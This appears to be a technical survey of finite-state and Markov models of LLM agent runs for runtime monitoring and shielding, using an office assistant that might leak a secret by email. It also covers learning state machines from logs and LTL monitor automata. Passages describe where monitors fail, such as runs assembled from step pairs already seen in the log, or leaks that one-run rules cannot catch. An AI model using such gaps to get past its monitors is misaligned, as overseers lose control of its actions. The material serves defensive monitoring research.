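# Finite-State Models of LLM Agent Behaviour for Runtime Monitoring

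## How an agent's run becomes a path through a state machine

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model carry out a task by calling tools, for example to open files, run commands, query a database or send an email. Each task leaves a record of messages and tool calls, sometimes hundreds of them. A finite-state model condenses many such records into a small diagram that shows a fixed set of situations the agent can be in and the steps that lead from one to another. Engineers have long used such diagrams to describe lifts, vending machines and network protocols. They are useful for agents because a second program, called a monitor, can follow the diagram while the agent works and raise an alarm or block a tool call when the agent takes a forbidden or risky step.

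### The agent loop and its log

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the language model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the language model responds by requesting a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a README file, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the language model again. The loop ends when the language model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool call. Each prompt therefore contains the previous one until the conversation outgrows the language model's context window. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version, so a monitor that depends on early steps has to keep its own copy of them.

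According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the language model only issues a structured request, and separate code carries out the operation and returns the result. A monitor can intervene between request and execution, but developers do not always have access to that point. Anthropic's own servers run web searches and a few other tools, and the developer's program usually receives the request and the result together, after execution. *AGATE* (2026), a runtime defence for agents, has a related limitation. A hook on tool calls exposes the proposed call, but the processes that the call starts, or the remote service it reaches, can have effects that the hook does not expose.

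Agent logs vary in what they record. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has standard fields for each tool call's identifier, arguments (a city and a date, for a weather lookup) and result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timing, and less often the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Codex logs reasoning as a readable summary and an encrypted body. Such gaps limit which rules a monitor can check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the recorded runs in three security benchmarks rarely include approvals and never include timestamps. Without this information, a monitor cannot check a rule such as "delete only after approval".

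### A leak made of ordinary steps

Take an office assistant with five tools. `read_public` and `read_secret` open files, `summarise` condenses the text, `save` stores the result in a private folder, and `send` emails it to someone outside the company. The log holds two runs, both harmless:

- Run A: `read_public`, `summarise`, `send`
- Run B: `read_secret`, `summarise`, `save`

The monitor needs to catch the run `read_secret`, `summarise`, `send`, which leaks the secret even though each of its calls also occurs in a harmless run. A check that examines each call separately, using only the tool and the recipient, cannot distinguish the `send` in this run from the `send` in run A. It must either block both, which stops the assistant from doing its job, or allow both. Checking the email's text would help in some cases, but a summary of a secret file may not look secret.

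*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) opens with the same sequence, in which an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and sends an external email. Kekatos and colleagues point out that money transfers and deletions have the same structure. A transfer can be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it, but the call itself contains neither fact.

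*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a call is wrong only because of what happened earlier in the run. The paper describes a program that checks every proposed call against a written policy, tested on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Of the 1,702 calls that the program stopped, 411 would have been fine in the current state of the database but lacked a required earlier step, typically identifying the customer or looking up the order. Of those 411, 164 broke no rules except two that are stricter than the benchmark's policy. Excluding them leaves 247 calls that were stopped because an earlier step was missing.

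### From messages to states

Comparing runs requires a symbol for each step, called its *activity*. In the office example, the activity is the tool's name. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) applies a fixed order of rules. The activity is the function name if the message contains a tool call, otherwise an action tag or command word if there is one, and otherwise the sender's role and the type of content. Across twelve public datasets, these rules gave alphabets of only 6 to 42 activities. Free conversation is harder to label. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a language model to read all the recorded sessions, write a shared list of labels and assign them to the turns, so that differently worded replies with the same function get the same label.

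Tool names can also be too coarse. If emailing a colleague is fine and emailing a stranger is not, `send` has to become two actions. More generally, any detail that affects what happens next must appear in either the action or the state (Baheri and Wei, 2026, *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*).

The *abstract state* is what the model retains about the run so far. An *abstraction function* maps a record of any length to one of finitely many abstract states. Designers commonly build this function in one of two ways. Cho and colleagues use the last activity as the state, so *k* possible activities give *k* + 1 states, including the start state. Baheri and Wei use a list of yes/no facts, such as whether an irreversible call has executed, and *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also uses such a list. The state is then the list of answers, so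 *n* facts give at most 2ⁿ states, and fewer if some combinations are impossible.

For the office assistant, two facts are enough: whether the agent has read a secret file, and whether it has sent anything out since reading it. If the second fact were only whether the agent had ever sent anything out, a run that emailed a public summary and then opened a secret file would end in the same state as the leak. The table traces run A and the leak under both schemes.

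| After step | Run A, last tool | Run A, facts | Leak, last tool | Leak, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_public` | no, no | `read_secret` | yes, no |
| 2 | `summarise` | no, no | `summarise` | yes, no |
| 3 | `send` | no, no | `send` | yes, yes |

After step 2 the last-tool state is the same in both runs, while the facts still tell them apart.

Dhodapkar and Pishori replace yes/no answers with graded scales: five levels for the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, four for the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and three for reversibility, which makes 60 states. The first two scales can only rise during a run, so the state retains the relevant history. In *ATLAS* (2026), a language model produces the abstractions, and an algorithm then learns the state model from them.

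### Machines, chains and decision processes

A *finite-state machine* consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of activities, a start state q₀ and a transition function δ, where δ(q, a) is the state that activity a leads to from state q. If δ(q, a) has no value, the machine has no step for a from q. Textbooks add a set of accepting states, in which a run may end, but Cho and colleagues treat every state as accepting. A run a₁, a₂, a₃ becomes a path that starts at q₀, moves to q₁ = δ(q₀, a₁), then to q₂ = δ(q₁, a₂), and so on. With facts as states, the leak is the path (no, no) → (yes, no) → (yes, no) → (yes, yes).

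A *Markov chain* assigns a probability P(s′ | s) to each transition from a state s to a state s′. The probabilities out of any state add up to 1, and the next state depends only on the current one. These probabilities are usually estimated by counting transitions. In the two logged runs, `summarise` leads once to `send` and once to `save`, so if the state is the last tool called, each transition gets probability 1/2. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do the same calculation for a household agent. From the state "in the kitchen, stove off", 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

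A chain of this kind mixes the agent's choices with the world's responses. A *Markov decision process* separates them by using probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that also depend on the chosen action a. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses to run a test suite, which may then pass, fail or time out. In the office, choosing `read_secret` leads to (yes, no) if the file server grants access and leaves the state at (no, no) if it refuses. *AgentGuard* also includes a reward for progress, which a monitor used only for safety can leave out.

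The separation matters when someone replaces the language model. A file system answers a delete command in the same way whoever issued it, so Baheri and Wei can compute a bound on risk that stays valid for a new language model behind the same filter. The bound holds only if the state and the action together capture everything the outcome depends on, a strong assumption that they test on logs.

### Three questions a monitor can ask

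A *monitor* reads a run step by step and gives a verdict before the run ends. A monitor that can stop a call before it executes is a *shield*. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a shield that holds each call the agent proposes and computes the state it would lead to. If that state is permissible, the call runs and the new state becomes the current one. Otherwise the shield discards the computed state and returns an explanation, so that the agent can try something else. In the office example, when the agent is in state (yes, no) and proposes `send`, the shield computes (yes, yes) and refuses the call.

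Here the monitor checks whether the transition is allowed. The same check can be made on a machine built only from the steps in runs A and B. With facts as states, that machine has no `send` transition out of (yes, no), so it can follow only two of the leak's three steps. Cho and colleagues call the share of steps a machine can follow its replay fitness, which here is 2/3. With last-tool states the fitness is 1, because run A already contains the step from `summarise` to `send`.

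A monitor can also ask how unusual the run is, which gives a graded answer instead of a yes or no. Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of activity a in state q as

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + |A|)

where C(q, a) counts how often a followed q in the logs, C(q) is the total for that state, and |A| is the number of activities. The added 1 keeps a step that never occurred from getting probability zero. The surprise of a step is −log₂ P(a | q), in bits, and the average over the run is its cross-entropy. In the state (yes, no), run B supplies one `summarise` and one `save`. Either of those has probability (1 + 1)/(2 + 5) = 2/7, a surprise of about 1.8 bits. An unseen `send` has probability 1/7 and a surprise of about 2.8 bits. The gap is small because two runs are very little evidence.

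Finally, a monitor can estimate the probability that a run will reach a bad state from its current one. Runs A and B are not enough to estimate this, since neither contains a leak. Suppose that in a larger log, an assistant that has just read a secret leaks it with probability 0.1 at each step, finishes harmlessly with probability 0.3, and stays in the same state with probability 0.6. The probability of a leak within two steps is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16. The probability p that the assistant ever leaks the secret satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so p = 0.25. The monitor can act on this estimate while the agent is still summarising, before any email exists.

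Dhodapkar and Pishori compute this kind of probability for a fixed number of future steps and intervene when it rises above a threshold. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use the complement, the probability that the run stays safe, and intervene when it falls below a threshold set by the user. A Markov decision process has no probabilities for the agent's choices, so Baheri and Wei assume that at each state the agent picks the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm. If the shield permits `send` after a secret read, the worst case in the office is a leak as soon as the mail server accepts the message. Removing `send` from the permitted actions in that state reduces the risk of this particular leak to zero.

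### Learned models and stated rules

The transitions in a model can be learned from logs of what agents did, or written by a person as rules for what agents may do. Koohestani makes the same distinction between conformance to predefined rules and the behaviour that emerges when an agent runs.

A single rule, no `send` after `read_secret`, is enough to prevent the office leak. This rule is a *safety property*, meaning that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps and no later step can repair it. Rules for working systems are longer. One rule in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) requires that before a shop's agent opens an order, it has looked up the customer by email, the lookup has succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules, in 583 lines of code, for the 43 tools in three customer-service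 domains. An automated step drafted definitions from the policy text, and people corrected them by hand. The rules cover only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

A learned model can reject a harmless run because it is new. The run `read_public`, `summarise`, `save` is harmless, but the fact-based machine built from runs A and B rejects it because it has no `save` transition from (no, no). A learned model can also accept harmful runs if harm is common in the logs. All 100 of the research-and-communication runs that Dhodapkar and Pishori collected ended in what they count as a violation, so a model of usual behaviour fitted to those runs would treat the violation as usual. A stated rule does not depend on what is common, but it covers only the harm its writer anticipated. For example, the rule against `send` does not cover an assistant that saves a secret summary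 to a folder outsiders can open.

Predictive monitors combine expert judgement with logged data. In the system by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, domain experts specify which abstract states are unsafe, and logs are used to estimate the probability of reaching them.

### Soundness, coverage and error rates

A monitor is *sound* if it flags every violation of the stated property. Sankar and colleagues proved their program sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, by showing that every call it admits satisfies the formal policy. The guarantee extends to the agent's actual effects if every consequential call passes through the monitor and the monitor's information about the database is correct.

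Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Baheri and Wei observe that a shield that only permits handing over to a human meets any limit on risk but is useless. It lacks *coverage*, which is how much of the agent's legitimate behaviour appears in the data used to build the model and is behaviour that the model allows.

Two further measures come from testing a monitor on runs whose outcome is known. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful runs it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless runs it flags. A sound monitor can still have a low detection rate if its rule describes a different harm from the one in the test set, as with the badly chosen folder.

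Dhodapkar and Pishori tested their Markov monitor on 38 violating and 34 safe runs. It flagged 36 of the violating runs and 4 of the safe ones, a detection rate of 94.7% and a false alarm rate of 11.8%. A language model that judged each step with no memory of earlier ones caught 20 violating runs and flagged 13 safe ones. When it was also shown the three most recent actions, it caught 22 violating runs and flagged 16 safe ones. This fits the argument that a monitor should carry the relevant history in its state, but the comparison is biased towards the Markov monitor because the ground-truth labels come from the same kind of tool-level rules that assign its states. Those rules cannot be based on what an email contains, so a run in which the agent removed the private details before sending can still count as a violation.

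## Learning a state machine from example runs: algorithms and limits

In the office example, a person chose the two facts that define the states. An algorithm can instead derive the states from recorded runs by deciding which moments in different runs count as the same situation. The main algorithms differ in how they decide this. None of them can recover an agent's full behaviour from recorded runs without further assumptions, which follows from a result E. Mark Gold proved in 1967.

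### Gold's theorem

An agent's *language* is the set of all activity sequences it could produce. Gold asked whether a learner that sees only members of a language can work out which language it is. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes the setting, in which the learner receives an endless list that contains every sequence of the language at least once and nothing else. After each item, the learner guesses a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the list.

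Gold proved that no learner succeeds on a class that contains an infinite chain of languages L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ … together with their union L∞. For the office assistant, let Lₙ contain the runs that read a secret file, summarise it between one and n times, and save the result. L∞ then allows one or more summaries, with no upper limit. A small state machine can describe each of these languages, and L∞ needs only a loop on `summarise`.

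For any given learner, the proof constructs a list of runs on which that learner fails. The list repeats the run with one summary until the learner guesses L₁, then the run with two summaries until it guesses L₂, and so on. If the learner never guesses Lₙ at some stage n, the list repeats the run with n summaries forever. This makes it a valid list for Lₙ, so the learner has failed on Lₙ. If the learner gets through every stage, the list contains every run in L∞ and nothing else, so it is a valid list for L∞. The learner has then changed its guess infinitely often, so it has failed on L∞.

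It follows that no learner can identify every finite-state language from positive examples. Johnson corrects two common misreadings of the theorem. It applies to classes of languages, since a learner can trivially "learn" any single language by always guessing that language. It also applies to every possible learner, so favouring small machines or cautious guesses does not help.

Cho and colleagues point out that agent logs contain only positive examples in Gold's sense. A failed or harmful run is still a positive example, because the agent produced it. A negative example would be a run that the agent could never produce, and no log contains one. Nobody can tell from runs A and B alone whether the leak is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

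One way around the theorem is to consider fewer machines. If the state is the last activity, a machine for the five office tools depends only on which of 5 first steps and 25 ordered pairs of activities it allows. That leaves 2³⁰ machines, about a billion, and a finite class cannot contain an endlessly growing chain. A learner that collects the pairs it has seen must therefore eventually stop changing its guess. But if the agent's real behaviour doesn't fit any machine in the class, the learner settles on one that allows too much. For this reason, Cho and colleagues describe their result as a machine for the observed steps, not as the process that generated them.

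Gold's result allows the examples to come in any order, however misleading. Another way around it is to assume that runs are independent random samples. The absence of a step from a large log is then evidence that the step is rare or impossible.

### Learning by asking questions

A learner can do much better if it can ask questions. *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model Checking Perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) traces this approach to L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, the learner can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a given sequence belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct, and if not, the teacher returns a sequence on which the machine is wrong.

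Two partial runs can share a state in a finite-state machine exactly when they allow the same continuations, and L* uses this rule to build its states. It keeps a table with partial runs as rows and continuations as columns, and fills in the cells with membership queries. Partial runs with identical rows become one state. When the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it to the table and checks for rows that now differ. In the office, a security officer could answer membership queries about whether `send` may follow `read_public`, `summarise` and whether it may follow `read_secret`, `summarise`. The answer is yes to the first and no to the second, so the two partial runs lead to different states.

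A learner that has only a log cannot get answers to such questions. Mao and colleagues note that exact answers are usually unavailable in practice and have to be approximated by testing. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) also explain in *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking* that Angluin's approach assumes a fixed answer for each input sequence, whereas a real device may react differently to identical inputs. An LLM agent that samples its next step does the same. L* is a better fit for a trained neural network that classifies sequences, because the learner can run any number of membership queries on the network.

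It also matters whether the teacher describes the language of the agent's acceptable runs, which a security officer can specify, or the language of its possible runs, which can be learned only from the agent's behaviour.

### Merging a prefix tree

Most algorithms that learn from logs start with a *prefix tree*, a machine in which runs share nodes until they first differ. The tree for runs A and B has 7 nodes: the root, three for `read_public`, `summarise`, `send`, and three for `read_secret`, `summarise`, `save`. It accepts the two runs and their beginnings, and rejects everything else, including the leak. It has no loops, and it grows with the log. To generalise, an algorithm merges nodes, which can make the machine accept runs that are not in the log.

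The simplest rule merges all nodes reached by the same activity, which produces the last-activity states described in the previous section. Cho and colleagues illustrate it with a run that searches, edits and searches again. The two search nodes lie at different depths in the tree, so merging them creates a loop between searching and editing. The merged machine accepts every run in the log and is the same whatever order the runs arrive in. In process mining, the study of business processes through their event logs, analysts call this model a *directly-follows graph*, because it has an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever immediately followed the first.

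In the office example, this rule merges the two `summarise` nodes and gives 6 states. The merged `summarise` state has arrows to both `send` and `save`, so the machine accepts the leak. More generally, an attacker can produce a run that the machine accepts by using only pairs of consecutive steps that already occur in the log.

*k-tails*, which Biermann and Feldman introduced in 1972, merges nodes whose continuations are identical for the next k steps. With k = 1, the two reading nodes merge because `summarise` follows both, and the two final nodes merge because nothing follows either. The resulting machine has 5 states. After a file has been read, `summarise` can lead to two different states, one that continues with `send` and one that continues with `save`. The machine accepts a run if any path fits it, so it accepts the leak. Merging the two states after `summarise` would make the machine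 deterministic, with 4 states, but it would still accept the leak.

With k = 2, the reading nodes stay separate because the sequence `summarise`, `send` follows one and `summarise`, `save` follows the other. Only the final nodes merge. The resulting machine has 6 states and rejects the leak.

| Machine | States | `read_secret`, `summarise`, `send` (the leak) | `read_public`, `summarise`, `save` (harmless) |
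|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 7 | rejects | rejects |
| Last activity | 6 | accepts | accepts |
| k-tails, k = 1 | 5 | accepts | accepts |
| k-tails, k = 2 | 6 | rejects | rejects |

Of two six-state machines learned from the same log, one accepts the leak and the other rejects it, so the number of states does not determine what a model allows.

The last two columns of the table are identical because the log is symmetric. Swapping `read_public` with `read_secret` and `send` with `save` throughout the log turns run A into run B and run B into run A, so the log stays the same. The same swap turns the leak into the harmless run in the last column. An algorithm that treats tool names as arbitrary symbols must therefore accept both runs or reject both. It needs information from outside the log to tell them apart.

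The hand-chosen facts can supply that information. Suppose we add a third harmless run, `read_public`, `save`, to the log. The fact-based machine now has a `save` transition in the state where no secret file has been read, so it accepts the harmless run in the table and still rejects the leak. The last-activity machine still accepts both.

Examples of forbidden runs can also supply it. RPNI, a 1992 algorithm by Oncina and García, tries to merge the nodes of the prefix tree in a fixed order and cancels any merge that would make the machine accept a forbidden run. If the leak is the only forbidden run, RPNI reduces the office tree to two states. In the start state, the assistant can read public files, summarise and send. Reading a secret file leads to the other state, where the assistant can only summarise or save.

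This is close to the rule a person would write, except that `save` leads back to the start state in RPNI's machine. The machine therefore accepts `read_secret`, `summarise`, `save`, `send`, so an assistant could save the secret summary and then email it. A second forbidden run would correct this, but only if someone thought to include it.

Without any forbidden runs, RPNI never cancels a merge, so the office tree collapses into a single state that accepts everything. Cho and colleagues saw the same collapse with EDSM, a related algorithm, when they gave it only positive examples.

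### Merging by frequency

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, uses the number of times each continuation occurs. Mao and colleagues describe a version of it that produces a Markov chain:

1. Build the prefix tree and record how many runs pass through each node.
2. Accept the root as the first confirmed state. Its children are candidates.
3. Take the next candidate and compare it with the confirmed states in turn.
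4. If a confirmed state passes the comparison, redirect the candidate's incoming transition to that state and add the counts of the two branches together. Otherwise, confirm the candidate as a new state and make its children candidates.
5. When no candidates remain, divide the counts by their totals to get probabilities.

This version gives each state a label, here its last activity, and never merges two states with different labels. If every comparison between states with the same label succeeded, the algorithm would therefore produce the last-activity machine.

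The comparison looks for the continuation whose probability differs most between two states. If the states have n and m visits, they can merge when this largest difference is below I(n) + I(m), where

I(n) = √(6α ln n / n)

and α is a setting that the user chooses. The threshold falls as visits accumulate, so the algorithm merges readily when it has little evidence and becomes stricter when it has more.

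Suppose that the office log contains many copies of runs A and B. The two `summarise` nodes differ as much as two nodes can, since `send` has probability 1 after one and 0 after the other. With α = 1 and 100 visits to each node, the threshold is about 1.05. No difference between probabilities can exceed 1, so the nodes merge and the machine accepts the leak. With 200 visits each, the threshold is 0.80, the nodes stay apart, and the machine rejects the leak. The change comes at 114 visits. (The formula breaks down for a single visit, because ln 1 = 0.)

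Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. If the assistant sent 5% of its public summaries and none of its secret ones, each node would need about 112,000 visits before this test separated them. The test is conservative, and Mao and colleagues observe that a smaller α may work better on a limited log. They choose α with a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises extra states.

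They prove that if a deterministic Markov chain generated the runs and α is greater than 1, then with probability 1 the algorithm finds the correct structure from some sample size onwards, counting states that behave identically as one. This does not contradict Gold's theorem, because random sampling excludes his misleading lists. The proof also assumes that recording stops independently of what the system does. Agent logs usually stop because the agent has finished, so applying the result would require adding a "finished" state that keeps repeating.

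### How many runs are enough

A learner can include a transition only if it has seen it. Suppose a machine has r transitions and each appears in a random run with probability at least p. The probability that N independent runs all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). The probability that they miss at least one of the r transitions is therefore at most r·e^(−Np). To keep this below d, it is enough to have

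N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/d).

Cho and colleagues apply the bound to the logs of a coding agent with r = 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, which gives 100 × ln 1020, or about 693 runs. In their data, dependence between runs raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

The bound is much more sensitive to p than to the other quantities. Lowering d from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the requirement from 693 to 854 runs, but lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it to about 6,930. The value of p is also the hardest to know, because it describes the rarest transition, which may not appear in the log. If a harmful step occurs in one run out of 10,000, a log of 693 runs has about a 7% chance of containing it.

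The algorithm's final step increases the number of runs needed. It deletes any transition that occurs exactly once in the log, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. This removes one-off digressions, but the bound counts a transition as found after one occurrence. If a transition must appear in two runs to be kept, the same calculation gives about 920 runs instead of 693. The step may also delete rare harmful transitions that a monitor's model should include.

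Transitions seen in only one run also indicate how much the learned state machine is still missing. The *Good–Turing estimate* divides the number of these transitions by the number of runs to estimate how many new transitions the next run will contain. If 7 transitions each appear in only one of 693 runs, the estimate is 7/693, or about 0.01, so at most about one run in a hundred should contain an unseen transition. For a monitor that raises an alarm at every unseen transition, this roughly predicts the false alarm rate before deployment, as long as the agent and its tasks do not change.

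The last-activity machine for runs A and B has six transitions, each of which appears in only one run. The estimated number of new transitions in the next run is therefore 6/2 = 3. Since each run has three steps, there is no basis in the log for expecting the next run to include a transition already seen.

### From transition errors to risk errors

The probabilities in a Markov chain usually come from counting transitions. A predictive monitor combines many of these estimates into one number, such as the probability of a leak, and combining them can magnify small errors.

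Suppose an assistant that has read a secret leaks it with probability 0.01 at each step, finishes safely with probability 0.01, and otherwise continues. The probability that it eventually leaks the secret is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. If the estimates from the log are 0.005 for leaking and 0.015 for finishing safely, each is off by only half a percentage point, but the predicted probability of an eventual leak is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25.

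A theorem limits this kind of error. A state is undecided if the agent has not reached the bad state but still could. C is the smallest probability, over all undecided states, that within ℓ steps the agent either reaches the bad state or can no longer reach it. If the learned chain has the same possible transitions as the real one, and for each state the errors in the outgoing probabilities add up to at most η, the predicted risk is off by less than ℓη/C. This guarantee is weaker when runs take longer to reach one of those two outcomes. In the example, η = 0.01, ℓ = 1 and C = 0.02, so the limit is 0.5, twice the actual error of 0.25.

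The theorem leads to a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which means that the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − d. Let B be the largest value of ℓ/C over the bad states of interest, and let d′ be d divided by the number of states. A slightly conservative version of the requirement is that every state must have at least

(1.1 B)² · ln(2/d′) / (2ε²)

visits. With ten states, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.05, that is about 363 visits per state if B = 1. With B = 50, as in the example, it is about 906,000.

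Wang, Poskitt and colleagues apply a bound of this type to their ProbGuard monitor. For self-driving cars, they found values of B between 10⁷ and 10⁸, because a car's abstract state rarely changes from one tenth of a second to the next. Values this large make the required number of visits impractical. For the cars, they use plain frequencies and settle for a guarantee about one property at a time. They deliberately use only 30 runs per driving scenario, which is too few even for that guarantee.

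A guarantee for one property needs far fewer runs. If every recorded run continues until it fails or finishes, the learned chain's failure probability from the start state equals the share of recorded runs that failed. About 185 runs are enough to estimate the true failure probability within 0.1 with 95% confidence, but an error of 0.1 is useless if the true risk is 1%. Estimating it within 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 18,400 runs.

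The exact match holds only from the start state, but a monitor needs estimates mid-run. In the last-activity chain for runs A and B, the probability of an eventual `send` from the start is 1/2, which matches the log. The chain also gives 1/2 from `read_secret`, although the only recorded run that read a secret file never sent anything. This happens because the chain's state after a summary does not record which file was summarised. More runs of the same two kinds would not correct the error, because it comes from the choice of states.

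Rarely visited states remain a problem for any estimation method. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) proves that the amount of data any learner needs, when it observes one long sequence of states, depends on how often the chain visits its rarest state and on the chain's spectral gap. The spectral gap measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

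### Impossible, suspicious or unknown

Suppose in a larger office log, the assistant leaves the state "secret read, nothing sent since" 95 times, never with a `send`. The model's designer has to decide what the absence of `send` means.

One option is to treat the missing transition as impossible. Estimating probabilities from plain frequencies does this automatically, since 0/95 = 0. A monitor that checks runs against a state machine then rejects the first `send` from this state because the machine has no such transition. But if the monitor instead predicts risk from a Markov chain, it computes a leak probability of zero and gives no warning while the agent prepares the email.

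The designer can also treat the transition as suspicious, meaning possible but unlikely. *Laplace smoothing* does this by adding a small constant to every count, as in the add-one formula for surprise in the previous section. With five activities, adding 1 gives `send` a probability of (0 + 1)/(95 + 5) = 1%. Adding 0.1 gives 0.1/95.5, or about 0.1%. This tenfold difference comes entirely from the constant, so anyone who sets an alarm threshold on such probabilities has to choose the threshold and the constant together.

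Wang, Poskitt and colleagues apply smoothing only to transitions that experts list as valid. The algorithm adds 1 to the count of each listed transition and gives all others probability zero. For example, a car that has collided can no longer count as having reached its destination, so that transition gets zero. This keeps the model from assigning probability to absurd events, but if the list omits a possible transition, the model can never predict it. In the office example, the list must include `send` after `read_secret` even though the policy forbids that step, because a model that treats it as impossible cannot predict a leak.

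The remaining option is to treat the probability of `send` as unknown and calculate a range for it. If the true probability were 3.1%, 95 steps without a `send` would occur only about 5% of the time, so the 95% confidence range is 0 to 3.1%. If the assistant finishes safely with probability 0.3 at each step, the probability that it ever leaks the secret is between 0 and 0.031/0.331, or about 9%. This range extends both below and above a 5% risk limit, so a monitor with that limit cannot use it to determine whether the run is safe enough. The monitor can instead refer the decision to a person or apply a stated rule such as "no `send` after `read_secret`".

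## What a monitor can guarantee from an abstract view of one run

A monitor can soundly apply a stated rule, such as "no `send` after `read_secret`", however few runs have been logged, as long as its abstract state retains everything the rule depends on. Researchers in *runtime verification*, the checking of programs while they run, have worked out which rules a monitor can decide, which it can enforce, and how much of the past it must remember.

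### From a rule to a monitor automaton

A *property* divides all possible runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a common language for writing properties. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic: G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on", and U means "until". The office rule becomes

G(read_secret → G ¬send)

which says that once the assistant has read a secret file, it never sends anything again.

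LTL formulas describe infinite runs, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define the verdict by the ways in which the run could continue. The verdict is *violated* if no continuation satisfies the formula, *satisfied* if every continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise. Suppose the office log also records a manager's approval as the activity `approve`. Three rules then behave quite differently:

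| Rule | Formula | Violated when | Satisfied when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending after a secret read | G(read_secret → G ¬send) | `send` follows `read_secret` | never |
| No secret read before approval | ¬read_secret U approve | `read_secret` comes first | `approve` comes first |
| Every secret read leads to a save | G(read_secret → F save) | never | never |

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the last rule during a run because, whatever has happened so far, the assistant could still save the file, or it could read another secret and never save it. *AgentLTL*, a rule language for tool-using agents by Elkoussy and Perez (2026), checks such rules only after the run ends. Since an agent's run does end, "eventually" can then mean "before the end", but by then the monitor can no longer block anything.

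A *monitor automaton* is a finite-state machine with a verdict attached to each state. The office rule needs three states, which we can call clean, exposed and violated:

| State | Verdict | On `read_secret` | On `send` | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | undecided | exposed | clean | clean |
| exposed | undecided | exposed | violated | exposed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

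Software can build such an automaton from any LTL formula. It translates the formula and its negation into two automata that accept infinite runs, and tracks both as activities arrive. The verdict is "violated" once the formula's automaton can no longer accept any continuation, and "satisfied" once the negation's automaton can no longer accept any. Bauer and colleagues use this method to obtain the smallest possible deterministic monitor, which reports a violation at the earliest step that makes one certain. For a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all of their monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

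### Which rules a monitor can enforce

The office rule closely resembles an example in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Schneider's automaton has two states and has no transition for sending from the second. If the program tries to send from that state, the monitor halts it.

Schneider studied monitors that see only the steps a program has taken so far and can only halt it. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. Whether a run is acceptable must depend on that run alone. Every beginning of an acceptable run must also be acceptable, because the program might stop at any moment. Every violation must show after finitely many steps.

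A monitor that sees only one run cannot enforce the rule people often have in mind for an office assistant, that no information about the secret reaches outsiders. Whether an email reveals something about a file depends on what the assistant would have written if the file had said something else, and a single run does not show that. The monitor can only enforce a stricter rule about single runs, such as forbidding the assistant from sending anything after it reads the secret. That rule also blocks emails that have nothing to do with the secret.

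Some safety properties are unenforceable too. "Never keep a customer waiting for more than 60 seconds" is a safety property, since nothing can undo a 61-second wait, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. It could enforce a limit of ten tool calls by halting the agent before the eleventh.

Halting an agent is drastic when it might have found a permitted way to finish its task. A shield can instead refuse the call and let the agent propose another. According to Schneider, this option does not change which rules a monitor can enforce.

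A monitor that can hold actions back and release them later is more powerful than one that can only stop the run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, model it as an *edit automaton*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. They require that the resulting run obey the rule and that a run which already obeys the rule pass through unchanged, which they call *transparency*.

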